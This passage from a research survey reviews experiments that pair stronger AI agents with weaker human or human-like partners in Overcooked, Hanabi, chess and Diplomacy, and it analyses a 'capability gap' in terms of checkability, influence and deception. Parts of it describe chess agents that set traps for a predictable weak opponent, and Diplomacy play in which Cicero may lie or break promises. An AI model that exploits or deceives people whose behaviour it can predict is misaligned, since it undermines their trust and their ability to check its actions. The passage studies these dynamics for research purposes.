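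Much of that strong correlation follows from the layout. Every soup in Forced Coordination needs four handovers (three onions and a dish), and the averages in the table are almost exactly four handovers per soup. The score there already reflects the handovers, so the new measure adds information mainly in kitchens where one cook could make soup alone.

Cooks can cooperate without passing objects, for example by taking one pot each or stepping aside for each other, so a low count doesn't always mean bad teamwork. The measure also treats any onion on a counter as a possible offer, when the person may have put it down only to free their hands. These onions probably don't explain the whole difference, however, because the same agents took most of what people put down in Forced Coordination.

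The agents may ignore offers because training never rewarded them for accepting. When Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive handovers to the training score of three of the methods, handovers rose during training and the soup score stayed about the same. This result comes from training runs and does not yet show that people would find the agents more cooperative.

### How much stronger the agents are

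A team score is clear evidence of useful cooperation only if it exceeds what the better cook could achieve alone. Carroll and colleagues give rough scores for one person working alone, which they used to discard poor recordings of human pairs. Over about 1,200 steps, these are 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, 150 in Coordination Ring and 180 in Counter Circuit. They also list 160 for Forced Coordination, but that can't be a true solo score because nobody can deliver a soup alone in that layout. The other scores are best read as estimates.

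The closest measure of how well an agent plays alone is its score with an untrained partner. The fictitious co-play agent delivered 8.6 soups in 540 steps with such a partner. At the rates Carroll and colleagues give for the other four layouts, one person would deliver about 4.7 soups in that many steps. The comparison is crude, because the two research teams used different versions of the game and an untrained partner can help by accident or get in the way. Still, it suggests that the agent is better at the game than a person.

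Speed may explain much of this lead. Carroll and colleagues' game ran at almost seven steps a second, and Strouse and colleagues' ran at five. A program can choose a useful action at every step, while a person has to look, decide and press a key. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely moved. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, a planning program lost many points when paired with their human model because the program expected its partner to move as efficiently as possible. An experimenter could separate the effects of speed and planning by letting the agent act only as often as the person does.

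The agent has also had far more practice. A fictitious co-play agent trains for a billion steps, the equivalent of more than three million one-minute games, while the people in that study had a tutorial and one practice game. Practised people make better partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Coordination Ring with four kinds of agent, and only one kind led to a higher average score than an expert human partner did.

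The agents can also lose their advantage when the kitchen changes. In tests that paired agents with each other, Jha and colleagues found that fictitious co-play and E3T agents trained in a single layout scored zero in 100 new layouts. The people in this section's experiments, however, could cook in kitchens they had only just seen.

Of the eight features of a capability gap, Overcooked reproduces skill difference in a narrow form, mixed with speed and practice. Experimenters can control dependence well, since both cooks need each other in Forced Coordination and neither needs the other in Counter Circuit. One-sided prediction is only partly present, because an agent can learn to predict people but people also learn an agent's habits within a few minutes. Checkability is high because the person sees every move and every finished soup. The agent's next move is harder to guess, and *On the Utility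 of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes an interface that draws its predicted path as arrows. The agent has no private knowledge of the kitchen, and without language it can influence the person only through its movements and actions. The players' goals mostly don't conflict because they share a score, although people may care about something besides points. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wants to make tomato soup, and a fictitious co-play agent spoils it by adding onions. Apart from speed, the agent's advantage lacks breadth, since the whole gap lies within one simple task.

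## Experiments with people and human-like partners in Hanabi

Unlike cooks in Overcooked, who see the whole kitchen, Hanabi players can't see their own cards and depend on what their partners choose to tell them. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed this card game as a research problem.

### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards. The players work together to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Every card on a stack is worth a point, so the top score is 25.

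On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight hints and gets one back by discarding a card or completing a stack. Playing a card that doesn't fit on any stack is a mistake, and the third mistake ends the game.

When a Hanabi team loses its last life, it gets zero under strict scoring but keeps its points under partial scoring. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compared 2,040 games between people and AI partners with 4,900 simulated games between rule-based agents. The human-AI teams did worse under strict scoring (7.2 against 10.7) and about the same under partial scoring (12.1 against 11.7).

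### One hint under two conventions

In this invented example, all five stacks are at 1 and nobody has discarded a card. Ana uses a hint to tell Ben that his oldest card is a 3. No 3 can be played yet. Ana can see that the card is the red 3 and that Ben's newest card is the red 2.

Some pairs use a hint about an unplayable card to mean "keep this one". Ben would then keep the 3 and do something else, perhaps discard the red 2. Other pairs use the finesse, a convention in which a hint about one card means that the partner should play a different card, whose position in the hand they agreed on beforehand. If they agreed on the newest card, Ben reasons that Ana wouldn't point to a 3 unless he also held the 2 that must be played before it, so he plays his newest card. The 3 can follow on a later turn.

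Ben can't tell from the rules alone which meaning Ana intended. He knows that his newest card isn't a 3, because the hint would have included it. If Ana's own hand is two 1s, a 3, a 4 and a 5, Ben's newest card could be any of 31 cards, and only the ten 2s would be playable. Based on the literal content of the hint, playing the card would therefore have a 68% chance of failing (21 in 31).

People who share the convention do far better than that. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) studied games from hanab.live, a website whose players publish and teach a system of conventions. They found 193 plays in which someone responded to a colour hint about one card by playing a different card that no hint had pointed to. Based on the literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays would have been expected to fail, but only 5.7% did.

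### People with a learned partner and a rule-based partner

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) tested whether a learned or a rule-based agent makes the better teammate for a person in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Twenty-nine adults each played three games with one agent and three with another, without knowing which was which. One agent was trained with other-play, the method meant to prevent arbitrary private conventions. The other was SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. In earlier tests with copies of themselves, the other-play agent had averaged 24.1 points and SmartBot 23.0. The researchers expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it.

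The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = .71). This is weak evidence that the agents were equally good partners, because individual results varied so much. One person's two totals differed by 57 points out of a possible 75.

The ratings were much clearer. In direct comparisons, people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, and rated it the more reliable partner and the better player. They also said that they understood it better and that it understood them better. Only the question about mental workload showed no clear difference. Even people who had done well with the other-play agent chose SmartBot. One person who totalled 70 points with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

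The nineteen participants who rated their Hanabi experience above 5 on a seven-point scale judged the other-play agent much more harshly than the ten less experienced participants did. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings.

### Why score and preference came apart

Some players reported a low workload with the other-play agent because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". An experienced player expects a hint to produce a particular response, and Siu and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable partner makes much of that experience useless. The score doesn't measure this frustration. The score also depends on the order of the deck and on how far the person adapts to the agent. Scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second.

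In a larger experiment, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for the behaviour that people dislike in AI teammates. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* reports that 241 people each played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a pool of eight. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the team's score correlated only weakly with the person's rating of the agent's teamwork (r = 0.20). Players could also press a button when a move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent could have known that the card was unplayable.

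Agents that discarded cards they knew to be playable also received lower ratings. The fitted line implies a loss of 9 points on a 35-point scale for each extra percentage point of such discards. But this figure is an extrapolation, because no agent except the random one made such discards more than about half a percent of the time. It is also based on seven agents that differed in many other ways.

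In the later experiment, people gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning. People can therefore like a learned partner, and their dislike in the first experiment, in 2021, applied to one particular agent. The first level of off-belief learning teaches an agent to interpret earlier moves only by their literal content, and each further level teaches it to interpret moves as if an agent from the previous level had made them.

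The first sample was also small, and about two-thirds of the people in it described themselves as experts. No participant played with another person, so there are no ratings of a human teammate to compare with those of either agent. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) allows this comparison because its 94 participants each played two rounds with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one.

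### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Each participant in the 2021 experiment needed one and a half to two and a half hours. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes how hard it was to recruit enough well-intentioned players and arrange anonymous matches between them. A team testing a new agent would have to repeat all this, and its volunteers would differ from the last team's.

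In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer models of human players as a cheaper test that other teams can repeat. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live and built two models for each version of the game.

First they trained clones, networks that predict a human player's next move from everything that player has seen so far. Clones copy people well in familiar positions, but one odd move can lead to positions for which they have seen few human examples. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 66% and 76%.

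The researchers then let each clone improve by playing with copies of itself, with a penalty for moving away from human play. Such a penalty is a form of regularisation. Training minimises

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D(clone, new model),

where L is the usual training loss, which falls as the agent learns to score more, and D measures how far the new model's move probabilities have drifted from the clone's. With λ at 1 the model would stay a clone, and with λ at 0 it could develop conventions of its own. After this step, the share of zero scores fell below 0.4% for all four models. The two-player models averaged about 23 points and the three-player models about 21.

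The improved models still play much like people. The two-player models choose the same move as the recorded human 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than their clones. They also give hints about as often as people do. Researchers similarly judge Maia, a model of human chess play, by how often its moves match those of human players.

Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 of the games, about 2% of the collection. They kept the rest private to encourage methods that need little human data, since large records of human behaviour are rare outside games like this one. They also keep the models on their own server so nobody can tune an agent to them. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for one run of 1,000 games. The public leaderboard shows the team's mean and median scores under strict scoring. An optional second test measures how well the agent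 predicts human moves in unseen games.

The table gives mean scores with the human models.

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 | not tested |
| Agent trained with a clone as partner | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Clone improved with regularisation | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
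| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Clone | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Human models with each other | 22.8 | 20.9 |

Off-belief learning scored highest in the two-player game without using any human data. The clone, trained on the released games, predicted human moves better than the other tested methods but scored lowest when playing with the human models. Copying people's habits helped little without the skill to recover from an unfamiliar position. Fictitious co-play, which had done well with people in Overcooked, scored less than two-thirds of the available points here. Its training partners varied in skill and habits, but they developed their conventions through self-play, and nothing in that training would lead them to the system that hanab.live players teach.

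### Language models in Hanabi

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played without any Hanabi training. A written description of the human conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, but its median score was still zero. The description made little difference with three players. The model played only 100 games, and newer models may do much better.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. Mixed teams reliably scored higher than teams of only the weaker model and lower than teams of only the stronger one. Learned Hanabi agents often score very poorly when mixed, so language models seem to have fewer incompatible conventions, possibly because they learned from similar text. Mixed teams of language models may thus better isolate the effect of a difference in skill. However, these models played with each other, so their scores don't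 show how well people would do with them.

### What a human model leaves out

Human models are limited by the games they are built from. All the games behind the challenge come from players who follow one family of conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their models with real people. The 2022 experiment, whose players ranged from newcomers to experts, suggests that results depend on which people take part. AI agents tended to work better with the less experienced players, while experts did clearly better with other experts. The groups were small, but an agent that works well with a model of experienced players could still work badly with a beginner.

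Imitation can also lose the rarer conventions. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human play kept the conventions people share with learned agents but lost those specific to people, such as the finesse. A check of average behaviour could easily miss this, because plays that follow a hint about a different card make up only about 4% of human plays. If the challenge's human models have the same fault, an agent could rank first on the leaderboard without understanding a finesse.

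Unlike the people in the 2021 experiment, a human model also doesn't get better from one game to the next, though it can respond to an odd move during a game. It doesn't tire, lose trust or complain. A person whose partner ignores three hints in a row may stop giving hints, but the model goes on to the next turn. Scores with a human model can therefore be too low for an agent that people would learn to work with, and too high for one that they would give up on. These scores are useful for comparing many agents early on, but they would not have shown the other-play agent's poor ratings.

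### Does Hanabi test a capability gap or a convention gap?

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari propose a measure that helps to answer this. For each card played, they calculate the probability of a mistake from the literal hints and the visible cards. Then

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

If six of 100 plays like Ben's failed, the gap would be 68 − 6 = 62 percentage points. Fukushima and colleagues prove that over many games the gap approaches zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. A positive gap can come from an arbitrary convention, but it can also come from a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards.

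Pairs of people had a gap of 26.2 points. With three rule-based AI partners, people chose plays of similar literal risk (38% to 41%), but their failure rate ranged from 14.4% with an agent called Full to 34.4% with one called Outer. Full chooses hints to prompt a specific action from the person, while Outer gives informative hints. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possible cards, but people apparently read a hint as a request to play, and often made a mistake when Outer had only been describing their hand.

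Agents trained by off-belief learning can score well without learning every convention that people use. The fifth-level agent averaged 24.16 points with a copy of itself, while the human games from hanab.live averaged 18.52. Like people, it had learned to treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable. But it almost never made the plays that a finesse calls for, and when it did, they succeeded hardly more often than expected from the literal information alone. An agent could not work out the finesse through better memory or calculation, because the rules don't imply it.

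Hanabi therefore mainly tests a convention gap. A near-perfect score with a copy of itself shows that an agent plays well with that copy, but is little evidence of how well it understands a person. Skill also matters, as the clones' failures show, but researchers can't easily measure it separately because nobody can play Hanabi alone. To study a capability gap, an experimenter could teach both partners the same conventions and then limit how much one of them remembers or how far ahead it calculates.

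Hanabi reproduces dependence most fully, since each player needs the other to learn about their own cards, but this dependence is equal on both sides. Private knowledge is also equal, because each player sees cards that the other can't, and neither has an advantage from knowing more about the world. Some agents and people differ in skill, although this difference is hard to separate from unfamiliar conventions. A person can only partly check an agent's play, because they see every move and its result but may not know what a hint was supposed to mean. Prediction can be one-sided when an agent has studied thousands of human games and the person has never met the agent. Hints let each partner influence the other, but the shared score removes any reason to deceive and any built-in conflict of goals. The game has no breadth, because the whole gap between the players lies within one set of rules.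 Taking turns also removes most of the speed advantage that agents have in Overcooked.

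## Superhuman chess engines paired with weaker partners

Chess, unlike Hanabi, can be played without a partner, so researchers can measure how much stronger one agent is before pairing the two. Hamade and colleagues used a small version of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely through self-play. They estimate its strength at about 3050 Elo. Its usual partner was Maia 1100, the version of Maia that imitates weak online players. Under the Elo formula, a 1,950-point gap means Maia would score about one point in 75,000 games. This is only a rough guide because the two ratings come from different pools of players, but Maia scored no points when it played Leela directly.

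### Two ways to share one side

In the tag-team format, a strong and a weak player share the white pieces, and another such pair shares black. Before every move, a fair coin flip determines which teammate makes it, and the two can't consult. Some sequences of coin flips favour one colour, so the researchers had the teams play each sequence twice, swapping sides for the second game. The researchers compare the format to a self-driving car that may have to hand control to its driver at any moment.

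In the piece-naming format, which chess players call hand and brain, the strong player (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player (the hand) chooses which knight to move and where. Maia, as the hand, picks its move at random according to its own probabilities, so the brain can't be sure what it will do. Hamade and colleagues cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who said that as the brain for a weaker hand he often chooses what suits his partner over what is objectively best.

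Leela makes no such allowance, and it helped surprisingly little. A team with Leela as the brain and Maia as the hand scored only 60% against Maia playing alone. Under the Elo system, a player rated about 70 points above its opponent would be expected to score 60%, and Leela is almost 2,000 points stronger than Maia.

### Three agents that allow for a weak partner

Hamade and colleagues built three agents that take the weak player into account. The look-ahead agent simulates the next two moves of the game after each move m that it considers, one by the opposing team and one by its own. Either the strong or the weak player may make each of these moves, which gives four equally likely cases. The agent chooses the m that maximises

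¼ × [w(m, 00) + w(m, 01) + w(m, 10) + w(m, 11)],

where w is its team's estimated chance of winning at the end of the simulation. The first digit stands for the opposing player who moves and the second for the teammate who moves next, with 0 for the weak player and 1 for the strong one. The agent uses copies of the other three players to simulate their moves and a fast version of Leela to estimate the chances. To save computing time, it considers only five candidate moves.

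In the piece-naming format, the agent chooses the piece type p that maximises

sum over m of P(m | p) × w(m),

where P(m | p) is the probability that Maia plays move m after hearing p.

The tree agent is Maia with search added. It explores many possible continuations, using Maia to suggest moves and evaluate positions, so it plans as if everyone played like Maia. The attuned agent is a copy of Leela that the researchers trained further on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

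The table gives each agent's win-share. In the team games, the agent and a Maia partner played against Leela and another Maia.

| Agent | Tag team | Piece naming | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | about 56% | 14% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55% | about 55% | 12.5% (tag-team version) |
| Maia in the strong player's role | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents beat Leela when each side had a weaker partner, but lost to it badly on their own. The tree agent scored almost nothing alone, yet it performed best in the brain role. Being weaker than Leela doesn't by itself explain these results, because teams of two Maias lost heavily.

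A variant of the attuned agent shows that a stronger player can be a less compatible partner. The normal version learned from the moves of both Leela and Maia. The variant learned only from Leela's moves, and it scored 36.5% alone against Leela but only 52% in the tag-team format. The researchers suspect that learning Maia's moves makes the agent a weaker player but a better partner, because it then plans partly around what Maia would do.

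### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

The opposing team also includes a Maia, so an agent that can predict Maia can win points by setting traps for it. Suppose a sound move gives the team a 60% chance of winning whoever replies. A trap gives 55% if the opposing Leela replies and 75% if the opposing Maia does. The trap averages 65%, so the look-ahead agent prefers it. Leela expects a perfect reply and plays the sound move. (The numbers are invented.)

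Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered the mover's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, the look-ahead agent lost 1.37 percentage points per move and the opposing Leela lost 1.16. But the agent's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The agent therefore lost 0.21 points more per move than Leela, while its partner lost 0.84 points less than Leela's partner, a difference four times as large.

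To measure tricking, the researchers compared the opposing Maia's errors after different moves. It lost 1.38 points more when replying to the look-ahead agent than to that agent's weak partner. A Maia playing against Leela lost slightly less after Leela's moves than after the weak partner's. The look-ahead agent also reduced its own partner's errors, by an estimated 1.88 points when the opposing Leela moved between them and 0.61 when the opposing Maia did.

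The researchers then built a version of the agent for each effect. One looked only one move ahead, so it could set traps but couldn't plan for its partner, and it scored 62.5%. The other assumed that the opposing Leela would always make the reply, so it didn't try to set traps and planned only for its partner. It scored 57%. Hamade and colleagues suspect that tricking is easier because the victim moves immediately, while a partner moves only after an opponent has intervened. The 57% better indicates how much this agent could contribute to a joint project with no opponents to trick.

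The tree and attuned agents had a slower effect. Their Maia partners made smaller errors than the opposing Maia even when no strong player had made either of the last two moves, which suggests that these agents had steered the game in a helpful direction much earlier.

In the piece-naming format, the tree agent was the best brain, even though Maia's moves with it were slightly worse on average than the ones Maia would have chosen alone. The tree agent and Maia agreed on the exact move 60% of the time, compared with 44% for Leela and Maia. When the tree agent redirected Maia to a better move, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after Leela's corrections. The tree agent's advantage seems to have come mainly from making the game harder for the other team. Only the look-ahead agent improved its partner's moves, by about 0.3 points per move.

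### Partners the agents did not know

The look-ahead agent's 66.5% result depends on having an exact copy of its partner, and no such copy exists for a human partner. Hamade and colleagues therefore tested the agents with partners that differed from the ones they were built for.

The researchers replaced Maia 1100 on both teams with Maia 1900, which imitates much stronger players. The look-ahead agent built for Maia 1100 still won in the tag-team format, with 53%, but scored 45.5% in the piece-naming format. The tree agent fell to 41.5% in the tag-team format. In the opposite test, agents built for Maia 1900 were paired with Maia 1100 and beat Leela's team in both formats. According to the researchers, agents built for a weak player set risky traps, which backfire when a better player sees through them.

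The look-ahead agent also played with 23 models of individual people, each trained on the games of one Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. The agent used the generic Maia closest to the player's rating to guess how the model would play. Its median score was 53.3%. After 3,000 games with each model, the agent had a statistically significant winning record with 18 of them, and the results for the other five were inconclusive.

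In two earlier cases, the agent had an exact model of the player and scored 68% and 66.5%, compared with 57% and 53% when it relied on the generic Maia 1900. Most of its possible gain with these two players therefore came from knowing the individual, so a strong player who knows only a partner's approximate level may be able to help much less.

The gain disappeared when the partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, a conventional engine, that was about as strong as Maia 1100 but made very different moves. The look-ahead and attuned agents built for Maia both scored 44% with this partner. The look-ahead agent scored 55% when it had a model of the weakened engine instead of a model of Maia.

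Often the only information an engine has about a new human partner is a rating. The original Maia uses separate models for different skill levels, which don't form a coherent account of how players improve. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced them in *Maia-2* with a single model that takes both the position and the player's skill into account. They report that it matches human play significantly better across a wide range of skill levels. A partner-aware engine could use such a model to adjust as its partner improves, but it would still miss much of what distinguishes one 1500-rated player from another.

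### People with Maia as a partner

Hamade and colleagues' experiments had no human participants, and they name tests with human players as a natural next step. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) tried the piece-naming format with 21 chess club members in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*. The AI partner was Maia at 1500, the level of an average club player, so this was not a test of a superhuman teammate. Participants' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, so some were much stronger than Maia.

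Before every move, the participants chose whether to be the hand or the brain. Each played one full game against a program of roughly their own rating. They won 13 games, drew four and lost four, a win-share of 71% when each draw counts as half a win. They did not play these opponents without Maia, so nobody knows how much Maia contributed.

Beforehand, 14 of the 21 people said they would rather be the hand if their partner were more than 100 points stronger, and 13 said they would rather be the brain if their partner were weaker or equal. Most people thus wanted the stronger player to name the piece, which is how Hamade and colleagues set up their teams.

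On a scale from 0 to 6, the participants gave Maia an average of 3.0 for trust and 2.7 for satisfaction. They didn't know its rating and had to work out its ability from its moves. One player lost a knight early and began choosing the brain role to limit what Maia could do. Another wondered whether an odd choice had a deeper reason. A third became convinced that Maia was playing badly on purpose, when it was only making the kind of mistakes it had learned from people.

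A person with a much stronger partner would have the same difficulty, since a brilliant move and a blunder can look equally strange. Hamade and colleagues' experiments leave this problem out because Maia, like the human models in Hanabi, doesn't simulate a person losing trust in their partner.

### Freestyle teams

People have also played alongside superhuman engines with more freedom in how to use them. In eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, an entrant could be a person, a program or a centaur, which is a team in which the person and the program analysed together and the person made the final decision. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, even though programs were already superhuman. However, entrants chose how to play instead of being assigned a format, as in an experiment, and the best-prepared ones may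 have preferred to enter as centaurs.

Centaur players said they succeeded partly by knowing when their own judgement was better than the program's. This may be a separate skill from playing chess well. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2022), who found no correspondence between the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments.

To study this skill, Shoresh and Loewenstein paired Maia 1900, which stood in for the person, with a version of Leela that didn't search ahead. Both engines proposed a move in each position. When they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between the two moves. The team played 1,000 games with each kind of manager against a version of Stockfish.

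In the first experiment, Maia scored 40% alone and Leela 35%. With a manager that chose at random, the team scored between the two. With a stronger version of Stockfish as the manager, the team scored 48%, and letting the manager calculate much further ahead raised this to only about 50%. This manager would have scored 94% alone against the same opponent.

The expert manager has the same fault as an engine that overrates its partner. It judges each proposal as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela have to play it. A manager that learned from the results of the team's games did better, with 54%. It saw only the position, not the proposed moves, so it had to learn which player to trust in which kind of position. Its network paid more attention to pieces under attack than to others, which suggests that it had learned some chess.

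The advantage of teamwork shrank as the strength gap between the partners widened. Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with three stronger versions of Leela and stronger opponents. Both managers still made the team better than Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the other two.

A third kind of manager, an oracle, still achieved large gains. It could simulate how the game would go after each proposal, including the opponent's replies. The oracle scored 80% in the first experiment, and in the most unequal teams it rarely followed Maia. The researchers conclude that the weaker player still had a few valuable contributions that practical managers couldn't find. This may overstate Maia's value, since a manager that knows how the game will go would benefit from any second option, including some poor ones.

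The study depends on Maia still playing like a person in positions that Leela helped to create. The researchers examined 10,000 cases in which the two proposed different moves. Maia chose captures, checks and castling more often than Leela did, as people tend to, but it did not show the human reluctance to move pieces backwards. This reasonably supports using Maia, though a human centaur player could also question the engine, try variations and change their mind, which Maia could not do here.

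### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The gap between partners can also narrow if the weaker one learns from the stronger one. AlphaZero trained without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

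They represent a concept as a list of numbers v, which they compare with z, the activity inside AlphaZero's network in a given position. For each plan AlphaZero chose, they take plans it considered and rejected. They then look for the simplest v for which v · z is higher throughout the chosen plan than throughout the rejected ones. Such a v might represent, for example, a way of improving the placement of the pieces over several moves.

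Most of these candidates were useless or already familiar. The researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished one in the relevant positions. This eliminated 97.6% of them. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent these concepts consistently better than human games did.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

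| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The published gain for the fourth grandmaster is 6 percentage points, which fits a final score of 7 of 16 better than the printed 7 of 15. With either score, the group went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving almost half. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

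In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four new ones.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the published pattern of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still more than twice this larger error, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

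The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for stranger moves. The researchers checked for a similar effect in the AI student by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less than from the concept puzzles. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The test also came soon after the lesson and measured agreement with AlphaZero, so it doesn't show whether the grandmasters went on to play better chess. Even if they did, an ordinary club player might learn nothing from the same puzzles, because these grandmasters are some of the best players in the world.

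Of the eight features of a capability gap, chess reproduces skill difference best, since the difference is huge and researchers can measure and adjust it. A weak player has trouble checking the engine's moves, because the reasons for them are often unclear, although the result of the game is always clear. One-sided prediction is almost complete when the engine has a copy of its partner, and weaker when it has only the partner's rating. Both partners see the whole board, but AlphaZero's concepts are a form of private knowledge. Partners can influence each other only by making moves and naming pieces, and the tricks in these experiments are aimed at opponents, never partners. Leela depends on its partner only because the rules require it, and would win more easily if it chose every move itself. The partners' goals don't conflict, though people may still suspect that they do, and experimenters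 can create a conflict by giving players advisers who may lie. The gap has no breadth, because the engine is superior only at chess, and taking turns prevents it from acting faster or more often than its partner.

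## How Cicero played Diplomacy with people

Diplomacy is a board game about the great powers of Europe in 1901. Its players do not share a score, unlike partners in Overcooked, Hanabi and the chess experiments. Only one player can win outright, but every player needs help from others to do well. Cicero, a program built by Meta, played the game with people in 2022. It had to win their support in written conversation, predict which of them would keep their promises, and decide which of its own agreements to keep.

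### The rules

Seven players each control one power: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. A player wins by holding 18 centres. Each power starts with three centres and three units (armies or fleets), except Russia, which starts with four centres and four units.

A turn begins with private talks between pairs of players. Each player then secretly writes one order for each of their units, and all the players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. Each unit has a strength of one, plus one for each unit supporting it, and luck plays no part.

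Suppose France orders an army into Belgium, where a German army is holding. The sides are equal, so the attack fails. If an English fleet in the North Sea supports the French army, France attacks with two against one and takes Belgium. But England can promise this support and then send the fleet somewhere else. The rules don't make promises binding, and France finds out only when the players reveal their orders.

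If nobody reaches 18 centres, the game can end in an agreed draw or at a time limit. A common scoring system then gives player i, who holds Cᵢ centres, a share of

Cᵢ² / (sum of every player's squared centres).

The shares add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum for the seven players as a group. Any two of them can still both gain share from the other five, so each pair has mixed motives. England may want France to take Belgium from Germany one year and hope to take it from France the next.

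Diplomacy adds this conflict of goals and also changes how players depend on each other. A player can choose among six possible allies, and a player close to elimination may need an ally much more than the ally needs them. Players also talk freely, so they can influence each other with arguments, threats and lies.

### Why self-play was not enough

Meta's researchers first worked on no-press Diplomacy, the version without talking. Their agent DORA learned the game entirely through self-play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that DORA was superhuman in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, however, one DORA agent among agents based on human data did no better than average, while one human-data agent among DORA agents lost by a wide margin. DORA could play well with copies of itself, but it had learned a style very different from the human one.

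The guarantee that protects an optimal player in a two-player zero-sum game does not hold in Diplomacy, which has seven players, because the result also depends on whom the others choose to help. People help players whose moves they recognize as friendly.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 62 people over 200 games, each with one program and six people. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third. Like DORA, Diplodocus trained through self-play, but with a penalty for departing from human play. The margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA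 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Starting from human play and then continuing with ordinary self-play was not enough. The resulting agent became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, and it scored 15% against a mix of other programs, compared with 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. Conversation makes the problem worse, because an agent that invented its own language through self-play would almost certainly not speak English.

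### From a plan to a message

Cicero combines a language model with a planning program. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained it on games from the website webDiplomacy, including about 40,000 with conversations and 12.9 million messages. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) divides the program's work into four steps:

1. Cicero predicts what every player will do, based on the board and its conversations.
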